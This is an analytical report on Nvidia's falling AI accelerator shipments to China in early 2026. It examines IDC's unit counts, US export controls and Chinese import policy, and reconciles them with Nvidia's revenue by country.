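# Nvidia's 678,000 AI accelerator shipments to China in the first half of 2026

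## AI accelerators and the rules on selling them to China

AI accelerators are the processors that companies use to train and run AI models, and the American company Nvidia is their best-known designer. Nvidia shipped 678,000 of them in China in the first half of 2026, 44% fewer than a year earlier, according to the market research firm IDC. Reuters saw IDC's report in October 2026, and other outlets repeated its main figures. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reports that Nvidia still had 34% of the market for data center accelerators, ahead of its Chinese rival Huawei. This is Nvidia's share of the number of accelerators shipped, regardless of their price or computing power.

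Nvidia's third of the market is surprising because the company reports almost no data center revenue from China. Its most advanced chips, the Blackwell generation, cannot lawfully enter the country. The older H200 can, but it brings in less than 1% of Nvidia's data center revenue, according to company executives cited in 东方财富网's *华为AI芯片中国市场出货量逼近英伟达* (2026). In its revenue forecasts for the quarter to July 2026 and the quarter after that, Nvidia assumed it would earn nothing from data center processors in China.

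The 678,000 units may consist largely of cheaper products, they may have reached China through sales that Nvidia attributes to other places in its accounts, or IDC may have overcounted. 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) notes that IDC did not specify which products make up Nvidia's share, or whether the figure includes the B200 and B300, the leading Blackwell chips.

### What one unit is

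Training an AI model means adjusting its numerical parameters using large amounts of data. Running the model, called inference, means using the trained parameters to produce an answer. Both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. An accelerator does thousands of these multiplications at once, while an ordinary processor does a few at a time.

Nvidia's accelerators are graphics processing units, or GPUs. In its February 2026 annual report, Nvidia dates the invention of the GPU to 1999, when its market was PC gaming. In 2006 the company introduced CUDA, a software platform that let programmers use GPUs for other heavy computation, and in 2012 a neural network trained on Nvidia GPUs won a well-known image recognition competition. GPUs are therefore fairly general machines. Other companies design chips for AI alone, leaving out the graphics hardware to make room for the arithmetic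 that models need, but programmers need new software for each such design. Huawei's Ascend line is the main Chinese example, and Liao Heng, chief scientist of Huawei's chip arm, has told reporters that Ascend's first obstacle was the software around it more than the hardware. IDC counts GPUs and other accelerators separately, and according to Radar Digital's *Nvidia falls to 34% in China and Huawei reaches 28%* (2026), the other accelerators outnumbered GPUs in the first half of 2026.

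In a count of units, each of these chips is one, however much work it can do. The differences are large. US export rules rate a chip by its "total processing performance", which is, roughly, the trillions of operations it performs per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The H20, a reduced chip that Nvidia designed for China, performs about 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a rating of 2,368. The H200 performs about 989 trillion, for a rating of roughly 15,800. Ten thousand H200s therefore have about the arithmetic capacity of 67,000 H20s, and a count of units shows them as the smaller shipment. (For running finished models the gap is narrower, because there the speed of a chip's memory often matters more than its arithmetic, and the H20's memory is nearly as fast as the H200's.)

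Prices vary just as widely. A gaming card may cost a couple of thousand dollars and a leading data center chip tens of thousands, so a supplier of many cheap cards can have a large share of units but a small share of the money spent. If IDC's total includes many such cards, a third of the units may be far from a third of the money.

### From Nvidia to a Chinese data center

Nvidia designs its chips and has other companies, chiefly Taiwan's TSMC, make them. It sells mostly to intermediaries: server makers, circuit board makers, and distributors. Two direct customers accounted for 22% and 14% of its revenue in fiscal 2026 (the year to January 2026), according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026).

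A Chinese internet company that wants a thousand accelerators will usually order finished servers. The server maker buys the chips from Nvidia or a distributor, builds them into servers, tests the servers and sends them to the data center. This can take weeks or months, and the chips may cross several borders on the way.

Under US accounting rules, a company records revenue when control of the goods passes to its customer. For Nvidia, this is normally when a server maker or distributor takes the chips, so a later resale adds nothing to its revenue. A market researcher can count a unit when the chip leaves Nvidia, when the server leaves the factory or when the server arrives in China. Press accounts of IDC's report do not give the point at which IDC counts.

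The two records can therefore differ without either being wrong. If Nvidia sold a card to a distributor in Singapore in November 2025, and the card reached Shanghai inside a server the following February, Nvidia would record a sale in 2025, possibly attributed to Singapore, while IDC might record a Chinese shipment in 2026. Nvidia's revenue would be the same if someone had moved the card into China without a licence. The reporting periods also differ slightly, since the first half of Nvidia's fiscal 2027 ran from late January to 26 July 2026, while IDC's half-year ended in June. Xu Zhijun, Huawei's rotating chairman, said in September 2026 that Nvidia's market share in China was difficult to establish, but that Ascend had probably overtaken it, based on the data Huawei could gather.

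### The American rules

US restrictions on Nvidia's chips began in August 2022, when the government limited sales of the A100 and H100, then Nvidia's best data center products, according to the blog longform.social, which cites Nvidia's annual report. On 7 October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls, issued general rules. They appeared in the Federal Register six days later as *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). Their stated purpose was to hold back China's military modernization and surveillance. The Bureau argued that advanced chips are used to train AI models, which can improve the design and use of weapons.

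The 2022 limits applied to chips that combined high processing speed with fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, whose slower links kept them under the limits. The Bureau of Industry and Security closed this gap a year later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), most of which took effect on 17 November 2023. The rule dropped the test of link speed and added one of "performance density", processing performance divided by the area of the chip. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment* that without such a test, a buyer could combine many small permitted chips to match a large forbidden one.

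The 2023 rule controlled any data center chip rated at 4,800 or more, along with smaller chips of high density. According to Export Compliance Daily, a lower tier began at 2,400 for chips of moderate density and at 1,600 for denser ones. Exporters needed a licence or an exception to sell chips in either tier to China, and the Bureau reviewed licence applications under a "presumption of denial", which in practice meant refusing nearly all of them. The H20's rating of 2,368 is just under the 2,400 threshold, and its density was too low for the 1,600 threshold to apply.

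These limits did not cover graphics cards and other chips rated below 4,800 if they were not designed or marketed for data centers. For more powerful consumer cards, the rule created an exception that requires the exporter to notify the Bureau before shipping to China, as Squire Patton Boggs' *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) describes.

Nvidia could sell the H20 to China without a licence until April 2025. Chinese companies had at first shown little interest in the chip, but orders rose early that year, partly to run models from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and perhaps partly because buyers expected a ban, according to heise's *Nvidia faces billions in costs due to new US rules* (2025). On 9 April the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip matching its memory or interconnect bandwidth. The government cited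 the risk that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer, according to the notice Nvidia (2025) filed with the US securities regulator. Five days later it added that the requirement would last "for the indefinite future".

In the quarter to 27 April 2025, Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s before the cutoff and could not ship a further $2.5 billion (Nvidia, 2025). It also wrote off $4.5 billion for unsold stock and purchase commitments. IDC's 44% decline is relative to the first half of 2025, so the comparison probably includes a good deal of buying ahead of the cutoff.

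The US government relaxed the requirement in August 2025 by licensing sales of some H20 products to some Chinese customers. Nvidia reported only about $60 million of H20 revenue under those licences.

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to "approved customers" in China, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The United States would take a 25% cut, which Loveless's *BIS Opens Door for Nvidia H200 & AMD MI325X Exports to China* describes as part of the deal. The legal text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), followed on 15 January 2026 and replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips rated below 21,000 with memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 meets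 both limits, as do weaker chips already on sale in the United States. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary responsible, argued in a bureau statement (2026) that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

The conditions are demanding. An applicant must show, among other things, that:

- sales to China will not delay any American order or divert manufacturing capacity from American customers;
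- the processing performance exported to China will not exceed half of what US customers have received of the same product;
- no military or weapons-related user will have the chips or remote access to them;
- the buyer screens its own customers and secures its site, and the Bureau has a list of intended remote users in China and seven other places;
- an independent laboratory in the United States has tested a sample from each shipment.

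The Bureau expected only about 100 more licence applications a year as a result. Case-by-case review covers only exports from the United States. The presumption of denial remains for shipments from any other country and for transfers between parties inside China, as Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) stresses. An H200 made in Taiwan must therefore enter the United States before it can go to China under this policy. At the same time, the government raised import tariffs on chips in the same performance range, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Routing the chips through the United States appears to be how the government collects revenue from these sales.

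### The Chinese rules

A Chinese buyer needs Beijing's approval as well as a US licence. 劉 (2026) reported in *2026上半年數據！輝達中國AI晶片出貨大減44% 市佔1/3強*, for the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, that Beijing requires companies to obtain approval before they import Nvidia chips, even chips that comply with the American rules. The public knows of this requirement mainly through the press, so its criteria are much harder to establish than the American ones.

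Chinese officials have given two kinds of reasons, security and self-reliance. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" in the H20, hidden ways to control or track the chips from outside. Nvidia denied that they exist. Successive American restrictions had also shown Chinese buyers that a foreign government could cut off their supply. By April 2026 Beijing was pressing government agencies and companies to adopt domestic chips, according to *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* (2026), a Reuters report in Khaleej Times. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) described the same policy in June. The policy became more explicit in September, when the industry ministry's five-year plan for information and communications called for large computing clusters and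 more work to adapt them to domestic chips.

Chinese antitrust regulators have also made preliminary findings against Nvidia over its compliance with US export controls, under which it sold degraded products to China. Game Industry Library's *NVIDIA 10-K FY2025* (2026) lists fines and business restrictions among the possible consequences.

Observers disagree about how much each government contributed to Nvidia's decline. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has repeatedly blamed Washington for handing a Chinese market worth $50 billion to Huawei. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, blamed Beijing. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) noted his view that China was "rejecting" the H200 on the day the Bureau released its new rule. According to the Associated Press account in ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026), US controls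 stopped H200 sales at first, and by the time Trump allowed them, Beijing had turned to domestic suppliers.

A combination of American limits and Chinese policy fits the dates best. The American limits explain why Nvidia could not offer Blackwell chips and why the first H200 licence covered only small amounts. Chinese policy helps explain why permission to sell did not restore the earlier trade. Lack of demand is a poor explanation. ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026), a longer version of the same report, cites analysts who described a continuing shortage of AI chips in China, and leading Chinese models still relied on Nvidia hardware for training.

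### What Nvidia could lawfully sell from January to June 2026

Under US law, the position in the half-year that IDC counted was as follows. Chinese import approval was a separate matter.

| Product | Position under US export rules |
|---|---|
| B200 and B300 (Blackwell) | No lawful route in practice: above the January 2026 limits, with a presumption of denial |
| H200 | Lawful with a licence. Case-by-case review began on 15 January, and Nvidia received a licence for small amounts in February |
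| H20 | Lawful with a licence, such as those granted in August 2025 for certain customers |
| RTX workstation and gaming cards not designed or marketed for data centers, rated below 4,800 | Lawful without a licence, provided that their bandwidth stayed below the H20's |
| Such cards rated at 4,800 or more | Lawful only with a licence or under the notification exception |

The rules on RTX cards matter most for a count of data center accelerators. Whether a card with a total processing performance below 4,800 needs a licence depends largely on how Nvidia designs and markets it. Separate controls on military users and supercomputers still apply, but a Chinese company not covered by them could lawfully buy workstation or gaming cards and then install them in servers to run AI models.

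## What IDC counted and how far Nvidia's shipments fell

Most press accounts of IDC's report retell the Reuters story of 13 October 2026. A reporter at the Chinese newspaper Southern Metropolis Daily also saw IDC's data, and the paper's article, republished by 东方财富网, adds unit counts for some of the smaller suppliers. The table combines figures from both articles.

| Supplier | Units shipped in China, January to June 2026 | Unit share |
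|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 678,000 | 34% |
| Huawei | 572,000 | 28% |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 133,000 | 7% |
| Cambricon | 50,000 to 100,000 | 5% |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 50,000 to 100,000 | 4% |
| Hygon | 50,000 to 100,000 | 3% |
| Moore Threads | 50,000 to 100,000 | not reported |
| All suppliers | 2,008,000 | 100% |

Nine of the 11 Chinese suppliers that IDC tracks shipped more than in the first half of 2025. Huawei's shipments nearly doubled from just over 300,000. Nvidia's figures are the hardest to interpret because IDC did not break them down by product. Nvidia had not responded to a request for comment when 凤凰网 reported the figures.

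### Checks on the secondary figures

劉 gives the market total as 2.008 million units, and Radar Digital gives it as approximately 2 million. Nvidia's 678,000 units were a rounded 34% of the market, or between 33.5% and 34.5%, which implies a total of 1.964 to 2.025 million. Huawei's 572,000 units and rounded 28% share imply a total of 2.005 to 2.082 million. Only totals between 2.005 and 2.025 million fit both suppliers, so 2.008 million is very probably IDC's own number.

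The split by type of chip is also consistent with the total. IDC counted 991,000 GPUs, 26% fewer than a year earlier, and 1.016 million other accelerators, almost 80% more. These add up to 2.007 million, a thousand short of the total, which rounding can explain.

劉 and Radar Digital both report that Huawei, T-Head, Kunlunxin and Cambricon supplied 95% of the accelerators that are not GPUs, but this widely repeated figure cannot be their share of units. A 95% share would be about 965,000 units, and the four companies shipped at most about 895,000, or 88%. Huawei and T-Head shipped 705,000 between them, Cambricon shipped no more than 100,000, and Kunlunxin's 4% share allows it at most about 90,000. The 95% may be a share of revenue, or Reuters or IDC may have included another supplier.

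### How IDC defines an accelerator shipment

*Worldwide Server Market Revenue Hits Record $166.3 Billion in the Second Quarter* (Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez, 2026), an IDC news release, gives the closest public description of IDC's method. It ends with the definitions for IDC's quarterly server tracker, a database of sales by supplier, product type and region. IDC defines a server as a computer that many users share over a network, unlike a "client device" such as a PC. It classes a server as accelerated if the machine has an accelerator embedded in it, but as non-accelerated if the end user adds the accelerator later.

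IDC then sorts accelerated servers by chip type. A GPU is typically a "programmable discrete graphics card". The other group consists of FPGAs, which customers configure after manufacture, and ASICs, which are built for one purpose and cannot be reconfigured.

These definitions are for counting servers, while the October report counts accelerators, and press accounts do not name the IDC product it came from. The two probably share a method. The October report also separates GPUs from other accelerators, and Reuters' story on IDC's figures for the previous year, *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market as Nvidia’s lead shrinks* (Pan and Chen, 2026), described the subject as China's "AI accelerator server market". IDC also produces a half-yearly tracker of AI infrastructure, which would suit a report on January to June. If the methods are the same, the count includes accelerators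 in finished servers but excludes cards that dealers sell on their own.

An RTX card can qualify under these definitions because they set no minimum performance and do not require Nvidia to have designed or marketed the card for data centers. A workstation or gaming card would therefore count if a server maker installed it before selling the server, but not if it was in a gaming PC or if a data center operator bought it separately and added it to a server already in use. IDC's full rules could still be narrower, for example by listing eligible models.

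Some indirect evidence suggests that IDC's scope is broad. DIGITIMES's *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* covers only "high-end" accelerators for cloud data centers. It forecasts that Chinese suppliers will ship 2.123 million in 2026, 136% more than in 2025, which implies about 900,000 in 2025. IDC counted 1.65 million accelerators from Chinese suppliers that year. The two firms may simply disagree about the same chips, but a gap this large would be easier to explain if IDC included many cheaper or less powerful ones.

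Unlicensed imports could also count, because IDC's published definitions don't include any test of legality. If a server maker bought smuggled chips, built them into servers in China and shipped those servers, they would fit IDC's definition of accelerated servers. IDC might not find out, since the people involved have strong reasons to hide the trade. If buyers obtained smuggled chips themselves and installed them in existing servers, the definitions would exclude those chips even if IDC knew about them.

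Servers that Chinese companies own or rent in other countries probably fall outside the count. Reuters described the units as shipments in China, and IDC's server figures list China, Japan and the rest of the Asia-Pacific region separately, which suggests that a server in Malaysia counts toward the rest of the region, whoever uses it. The exact rule is in the taxonomy for IDC's server tracker, which has chapters on "geographic segmentation" and "unit recognition". The second presumably defines when a shipment counts. IDC sells such documents to its clients and charges $7,500 for a related 25-page taxonomy on accelerated computing (IDC, 2024).

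It is also unclear from press accounts whether one unit is a card or a chip. Pan and Chen used "cards" for Nvidia and "chips" for Huawei, apparently as synonyms, but a card with two processors could count as one unit or two.

IDC's rules for its clients help explain why the supplier figures reached the public through journalists. Clients that quote IDC's data on China may not name their competitors and must write "Company A" and "Company B" instead, according to IDC's (2025) tracker guidelines. Under the same guidelines, IDC declares a tie in AI infrastructure when two companies' shares differ by 0.1 percentage points or less. For some other markets, the limit within a single country is 2 points. Nvidia's lead over Huawei is about 5 points, more than either limit, so IDC would not call it a tie. These margins are of little help in judging errors from hidden sales, which could affect one supplier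 far more than another.

### The size of the decline

IDC's 44% decline implies that Nvidia shipped about 1.21 million units in the first half of 2025 (678,000 divided by 0.56), roughly 530,000 more than in the first half of 2026. Because IDC's percentage is rounded, the 2025 figure could be anywhere from 1.20 to 1.22 million.

This comparison leaves out the second half of 2025. Pan and Chen reported that IDC had counted around 2.2 million Nvidia cards for all of 2025, 55% of a market of approximately 4 million. Chinese suppliers shipped 1.65 million, about half of them from Huawei, and the American company AMD shipped 160,000. Subtracting the 1.21 million Nvidia cards shipped in the first half of 2025 from the 2.2 million leaves 0.99 million for the second half. Nvidia's shipments then fell about 31%, to 678,000, in the first half of 2026.

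The second result is less exact because "around 2.2 million" could mean anything from 2.15 to 2.25 million. Since the 44% is also rounded, Nvidia's shipments in the second half of 2025 could be anywhere between 0.93 and 1.05 million.

| 678,000 compared with | Nvidia units in that period | Decline | Range from rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 1.21 million | 44% | 43.5% to 44.5% |
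| Average half-year in 2025 | 1.10 million | 38% | 37% to 40% |
| Second half of 2025 | 0.99 million | 31% | 27% to 35% |

Nvidia's decline got steeper. Shipments fell by about 18% from the first half of 2025 to the second, and then by 31% in the first half of 2026. Rounding in the underlying figures doesn't change this, because the first fall is at most 24% and the second at least 27%. Comparisons between consecutive half-years may include a seasonal effect, which the year-on-year figure avoids.

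A difference in scope between IDC's two reports would matter more than rounding. The 2025 total covered Nvidia, AMD and Chinese chipmakers, and the October report may include others. IDC may also have revised its 2025 figures since April. In its guidelines, IDC tells clients to cite only the latest version of a tracker, which suggests that versions can differ. If, for example, the October report included types of Nvidia card that the April report left out, 1.21 million would be too much to subtract from 2.2 million. Nvidia would have shipped more than 0.99 million units in the second half of 2025, and the latest fall would be steeper than 31%.

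A rough check using Huawei's figures shows no sign of a mismatch. Huawei shipped 812,000 units in 2025, according to the April report, and just over 300,000 of those in the first half, according to the October report. That leaves about 500,000 for the second half of 2025, which fits well between the first-half figure and the 572,000 for the first half of 2026. A large change in what IDC counted would probably have produced a jump. The check does not rule out a change that affected only Nvidia's products.

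IDC expects GPU shipments to recover somewhat in the second half of 2026. According to 劉, it forecasts that accelerator shipments in China will rise 19% over the whole year while GPU shipments fall 9%. A 9% fall would be about 225,000 units, since Nvidia, AMD and the Chinese GPU makers MetaX and Iluvatar together shipped roughly 2.5 million GPUs in 2025. First-half GPU shipments were already down by about 350,000 from a year earlier, so second-half shipments would have to be up by more than 100,000 for the forecast to come true. Press accounts do not divide the forecast by supplier, so the additional GPUs could come from Nvidia's competitors.

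### Market size and market share

Nvidia shipped less even though the Chinese market grew by about 5%, which means Chinese companies were getting more accelerators from other suppliers. The 5% is calculated from the growth rates in the October report. The 991,000 GPUs shipped in the first half of 2026 were 26% fewer than a year earlier, so the figure for the first half of 2025 was about 1.34 million. The 1.016 million other accelerators were almost 80% more than a year earlier, so that figure was about 0.56 million. The 2025 total was therefore about 1.90 million, or as high as 1.92 million allowing for rounding, compared with about 2.01 million in 2026.

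Subtracting this total from IDC's figure for all of 2025 gives shipments for the second half of that year. The result, shown in the middle column below, is reliable only if the two reports have the same scope.

| | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All suppliers | 1.90 million | 2.11 million | 2.01 million |
| Nvidia | 1.21 million | 0.99 million | 0.68 million |
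| All other suppliers | 0.69 million | 1.12 million | 1.33 million |
| Nvidia's unit share | 64% | 47% | 34% |

If Nvidia had kept its 64% share, market growth would have raised its shipments by about 66,000 units, to 1.28 million. Instead its share fell by 30 percentage points, which in a market of 2.01 million units meant a loss of about 599,000. The net result was the actual decline of 533,000. (Calculating the effect of the lost share first gives a loss of 568,000 and a gain of 35,000 from market growth.) Either way, the loss of share accounts for more than the whole decline, because the market was growing.

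Nvidia could have lost share even if every customer still preferred its chips, because American and Chinese rules both limited what it could deliver.

Other suppliers shipped about 640,000 more units than a year earlier, which exceeds the number Nvidia lost. Huawei contributed up to 270,000 of the increase. Much of the rest came from other makers of chips designed only for AI, but rival GPU makers gained too. Subtracting Nvidia's 678,000 units, all of them GPUs, from total GPU shipments leaves 313,000 from other companies in the first half of 2026, compared with between 110,000 and 150,000 a year earlier. Nvidia's share of GPU shipments in China fell from about 90% to 68%, so a shift from GPUs to another type of chip doesn't fully explain its decline.

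The last two columns of the table show that Nvidia's shipments fell by about 310,000 units between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while other suppliers added only about 210,000. The whole market shrank by about 5%, or between 2% and 8% allowing for rounding. Chinese suppliers were still growing, but apparently too slowly to make up for Nvidia's decline. This would fit reports of an AI chip shortage in China, although a seasonal dip in orders could produce the same figures.

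Revenue can change by a very different amount from unit shipments. Worldwide, GPU server shipments fell by 10.8% in the second quarter of 2026, but revenue from them rose by 28.1% because the average price rose from about $118,600 to $170,200. Stolarski and colleagues attribute the higher prices mainly to memory and to component shortages. In China, total server revenue rose by 43.4% in the same quarter, to $26.4 billion, while accelerator units for the half-year rose by only about 5%. Nvidia's revenue from China could have fallen by much more or much less than 44%, depending on which products the 678,000 units were and what the equivalent units cost a year earlier.

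### Early 2025 as a basis for comparison

Early 2025 was probably an unusually strong period, which would make the decline look larger. Chinese companies bought large numbers of H20s before the American licence requirement of April 2025. Server sales were also growing quickly worldwide. They reached $95.2 billion in the first quarter of 2025, up 134.1% from a year earlier, the fastest growth the tracker had recorded, according to IDC's *Worldwide Server Market Value Will Reach 366 billion in 2025* (2025).

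Some of that strength was ordinary growth. In February 2025, two months before the cutoff, IDC and the Chinese server maker Inspur forecast that China's AI computing market would grow 36.2% that year, to $25.9 billion, as 谷 reported at the time. They expected the country's AI computing capacity to grow 43%. These forecasts suggest that Chinese demand would have risen sharply in 2025 even without fears of a ban.

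The first half of 2025 also included more than two months in which Nvidia could not ship H20s to China, which partly offset the rush before the cutoff in the half-year total. TechInsights' *Narrative* (2025), a market review of the second quarter, valued the world market for data center processors at $44.7 billion and said growth had slowed since the first quarter. TechInsights had revised its figures mainly because of delayed and possibly cancelled GPU shipments to China.

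Nvidia shipped about 220,000 more units in the first half of 2025 than in the second. If stockpiling accounted for all of that difference, it would explain about two fifths of the year-on-year decline, but not the 31% fall from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026. The effect of stockpiling could be larger if IDC counts accelerators only when finished servers ship, because H20s that Nvidia sold in March 2025 might then have entered the count in the summer or autumn and raised the second-half figure too.

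Stockpiling may also have affected the 2026 figure. Stolarski and colleagues report that buyers around the world ordered components and complete systems early in 2026 to protect themselves against rising prices and shortages. If Chinese companies did the same with the Nvidia products they could get, the 678,000 shipments exceeded their normal demand, and the 44% figure understates the decline.

IDC's figures imply that Nvidia shipped about a million accelerators in China in the second half of 2025, a number that H20 sales cannot easily explain. Nvidia could sell the H20 only under licence in those six months, and it reported only about $60 million of revenue from such sales. Either a very large number of H20s from before the cutoff took months to show up in IDC's count, or other products made up much of the million. The gap between IDC's count and Nvidia's known sales of data center chips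 to China therefore seems to have opened before 2026.

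## What Nvidia's accounts show about China

Nvidia's revenue from customers based in China and Hong Kong was $12.4 billion in the first half of fiscal 2027, 9% less than a year earlier. Over nearly the same months, IDC's count of Nvidia's shipments in China fell by 44%. The two figures are not directly comparable because the revenue includes products that are not AI accelerators and may include products that never entered China. It also leaves out chips that reached China through companies based elsewhere.

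### Revenue from China by quarter

Nvidia reports revenue by country in its quarterly (10-Q) and annual (10-K) filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. In the table, the figures for the July quarters come from Nvidia (2026) and those for the April quarters from Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2026). The annual report for fiscal 2026, excerpted in edgar.tools' *Segment Information*, lists $19.68 billion in revenue from China for the year. Subtracting the first half leaves $6.03 billion for the October 2025 and January 2026 quarters together.

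| Quarter ending | Revenue from China, including Hong Kong | Total revenue | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 April 2025 | $9.66 billion | $44.06 billion | 21.9% |
| 27 July 2025 | $3.99 billion | $46.74 billion | 8.5% |
| 26 October 2025 and 25 January 2026, combined | $6.03 billion | $125.13 billion | 4.8% |
| 26 April 2026 | $4.55 billion | $81.62 billion | 5.6% |
| 26 July 2026 | $7.88 billion | $96.22 billion | 8.2% |
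| 25 October 2026 | not published with the results | $115.8 billion | unknown |

Nvidia announced its October 2026 results on 17 November, but it normally gives the breakdown by country in its 10-Q. It was filing the 10-Q later than usual, as Seyfferth reported in *Nvidia reicht Quartalsbericht bei der SEC erst später ein* (2026).

Revenue from China fell 53% year on year in the April 2026 quarter and then rose 98% in the July quarter. Uneven sales in 2025 account for much of both changes. Chinese customers bought H20s heavily in the April 2025 quarter, until the US licence requirement stopped the sales, and bought none the next quarter. Revenue for the two quarters combined, which evens out this swing, fell from $13.64 billion in 2025 to $12.43 billion in 2026.

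China's share of revenue fell much further, from 15.0% to 7.0%, mainly because Nvidia's sales to the rest of the world more than doubled. If revenue from China had stayed level, its share would still have dropped to 7.6%. In fiscal 2024 and 2025, China provided about a fifth of Nvidia's revenue.

Nvidia's revenue from China does not follow IDC's count. IDC's figures imply shipments of 1.21 million, 0.99 million and 0.68 million units in three successive half-years, while revenue was $13.6 billion, $6.0 billion and $12.4 billion. Between the last two periods, units fell by about 31% and revenue doubled. Nvidia's half-years end almost four weeks after IDC's, so a very strong July could account for part of the difference. But the April 2026 quarter, which ended before July, already brought in 50% more than the average of the two quarters before it. Either the price per unit rose enormously or,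 more likely, the accelerators IDC counted were only a modest part of this revenue.

### H20 and H200 sales

Nvidia's H20 sales in China fell from $4.6 billion in one quarter to almost nothing. In the quarter to July 2025, Nvidia sold no H20s to customers based in China and about $650 million worth elsewhere (Nvidia, 2025). Sales under the August 2025 licences then brought in about $60 million, or 1% of Nvidia's revenue from China in the following two quarters.

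The $4.5 billion write-down in the April 2025 quarter was separate from these lost sales. A company has to reduce the recorded value of stock it no longer expects to sell at a profit and recognize a loss on components it has promised to buy but cannot use. Nvidia added both to its cost of revenue, so the charge lowered its profit but not its revenue. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of the products, was 60.5% that quarter and would have been about 71% without the charge.

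A company that later sells stock it has written down reverses part of the charge. Nvidia reversed $180 million in the July 2025 quarter because of the H20 sales outside China. The $4.5 billion charge doesn't show how many H20s went unsold, because it is based on cost rather than selling prices and includes payments due to suppliers for chips that Nvidia may never have finished.

H200 sales came later and were much smaller. In its report for the April 2026 quarter, Nvidia said it had earned nothing under its H200 licences and did not know whether China would allow the chips in. It shipped no data center products from the Hopper generation, which includes the H20 and the H200, to China that quarter.

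In its next report, filed on 26 August 2026, Nvidia wrote that the licensed H200 shipments made up "less than 1% of Data Center revenue in our most recent quarter", which ran from 27 April to 26 July. Nvidia applied the same limit to all Hopper data center products shipped to China, so H20s could not have added much.

Data Center revenue in that quarter was $89.0 billion, so the H200 sales were below $890 million, enough for tens of thousands of chips but not hundreds of thousands. There were none in the previous quarter, so $890 million is also the limit for the half-year, about 0.5% of Data Center revenue over those six months. 东方财富网 reported the 1% figure alongside IDC's half-year count without saying what period the 1% covered. Nvidia may also have shipped some of the H200s in July, too late to be included in IDC's count.

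The limit does not apply to newer products such as Nvidia's current RTX workstation cards, which belong to the Blackwell generation. Nvidia could have sold any number of these cards in China without contradicting either version of the statement.

Nvidia says its H200 sales were low because the Chinese government restricted them, which kept it from using its licences in full. It took a charge of $0.4 billion in the first half of fiscal 2027 for excess H200 stock and purchase commitments, about a tenth of the H20 charge. It also pays the US government's 25% cut of H200 sales in China, collected as an import tariff, and has not been able to pass any of it on to customers.

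Taking Hopper chips out of the figures changes the comparison between the two half-years:

| | First half of fiscal 2026 | First half of fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from China | $13.6 billion | $12.4 billion |
| Hopper data center products | $4.6 billion | less than $0.9 billion |
| Everything else | about $9.0 billion | $11.5 to $12.4 billion |

On these figures, Nvidia's revenue from China, excluding H20 sales, grew by 28% to 37%. This assumes that Nvidia sold all the H20s directly to companies based in China. If Taiwanese server makers bought some of them, the China figure never included those sales, and the growth was smaller. The assumption is probably close to the truth, because revenue from China fell by $5.7 billion in the quarter when H20 sales stopped, which is more than the previous quarter's total H20 sales.

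### How Nvidia assigns revenue to a country

Nvidia assigns each sale to the country where the direct customer is headquartered. Direct customers include server makers, graphics card makers, distributors and some cloud companies. A company that buys Nvidia chips inside someone else's server is an indirect customer, and neither its location nor the place where the chips end up affects the figures.

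Nvidia adopted this method in the quarter to October 2025. Before that, it assigned revenue by billing address. On the old basis, China accounted for $17.1 billion in fiscal 2025 and Singapore for $23.7 billion, according to Bullfincher's *NVIDIA Corporation's Revenue by Region*. On the new basis, China's figure for the same year is $25.0 billion, 46% more, and Singapore no longer has its own line.

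On the new basis, around $27 billion of revenue moved from Singapore and other smaller locations to the three countries that Nvidia still lists, with about $16 billion going to the United States, $8 billion to China and $3 billion to Taiwan. Many of the customers that Nvidia billed in Singapore were therefore branches of American companies, but a substantial part of the money came from Chinese ones. The 2025 figures in the tables above all use the new basis. Comparing an originally published figure for early 2025 with one for 2026 makes revenue from China look stronger than it was.

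Neither method records where the chips go, and each misses different sales:

| Sale | Country by billing address | Country by headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese internet company buys chips through its Singapore subsidiary | Singapore | China |
| A Taiwanese server maker buys chips and delivers the servers to Shanghai | Usually Taiwan | Taiwan |
| A distributor based in Singapore resells chips to a buyer in China | Singapore | Singapore, within "Other" |
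| A Chinese server maker buys chips for servers it will deliver to Europe | Usually China | China |

Nvidia's Taiwan revenue could include the most hidden sales to China. Revenue from customers based in Taiwan rose from $16.6 billion in the first half of fiscal 2026 to $39.0 billion a year later. Most of the servers these customers built presumably went to American cloud companies. But if 5% of the chips by value had gone to China, that would be almost $2 billion, more than twice the upper limit for Nvidia's H200 sales there.

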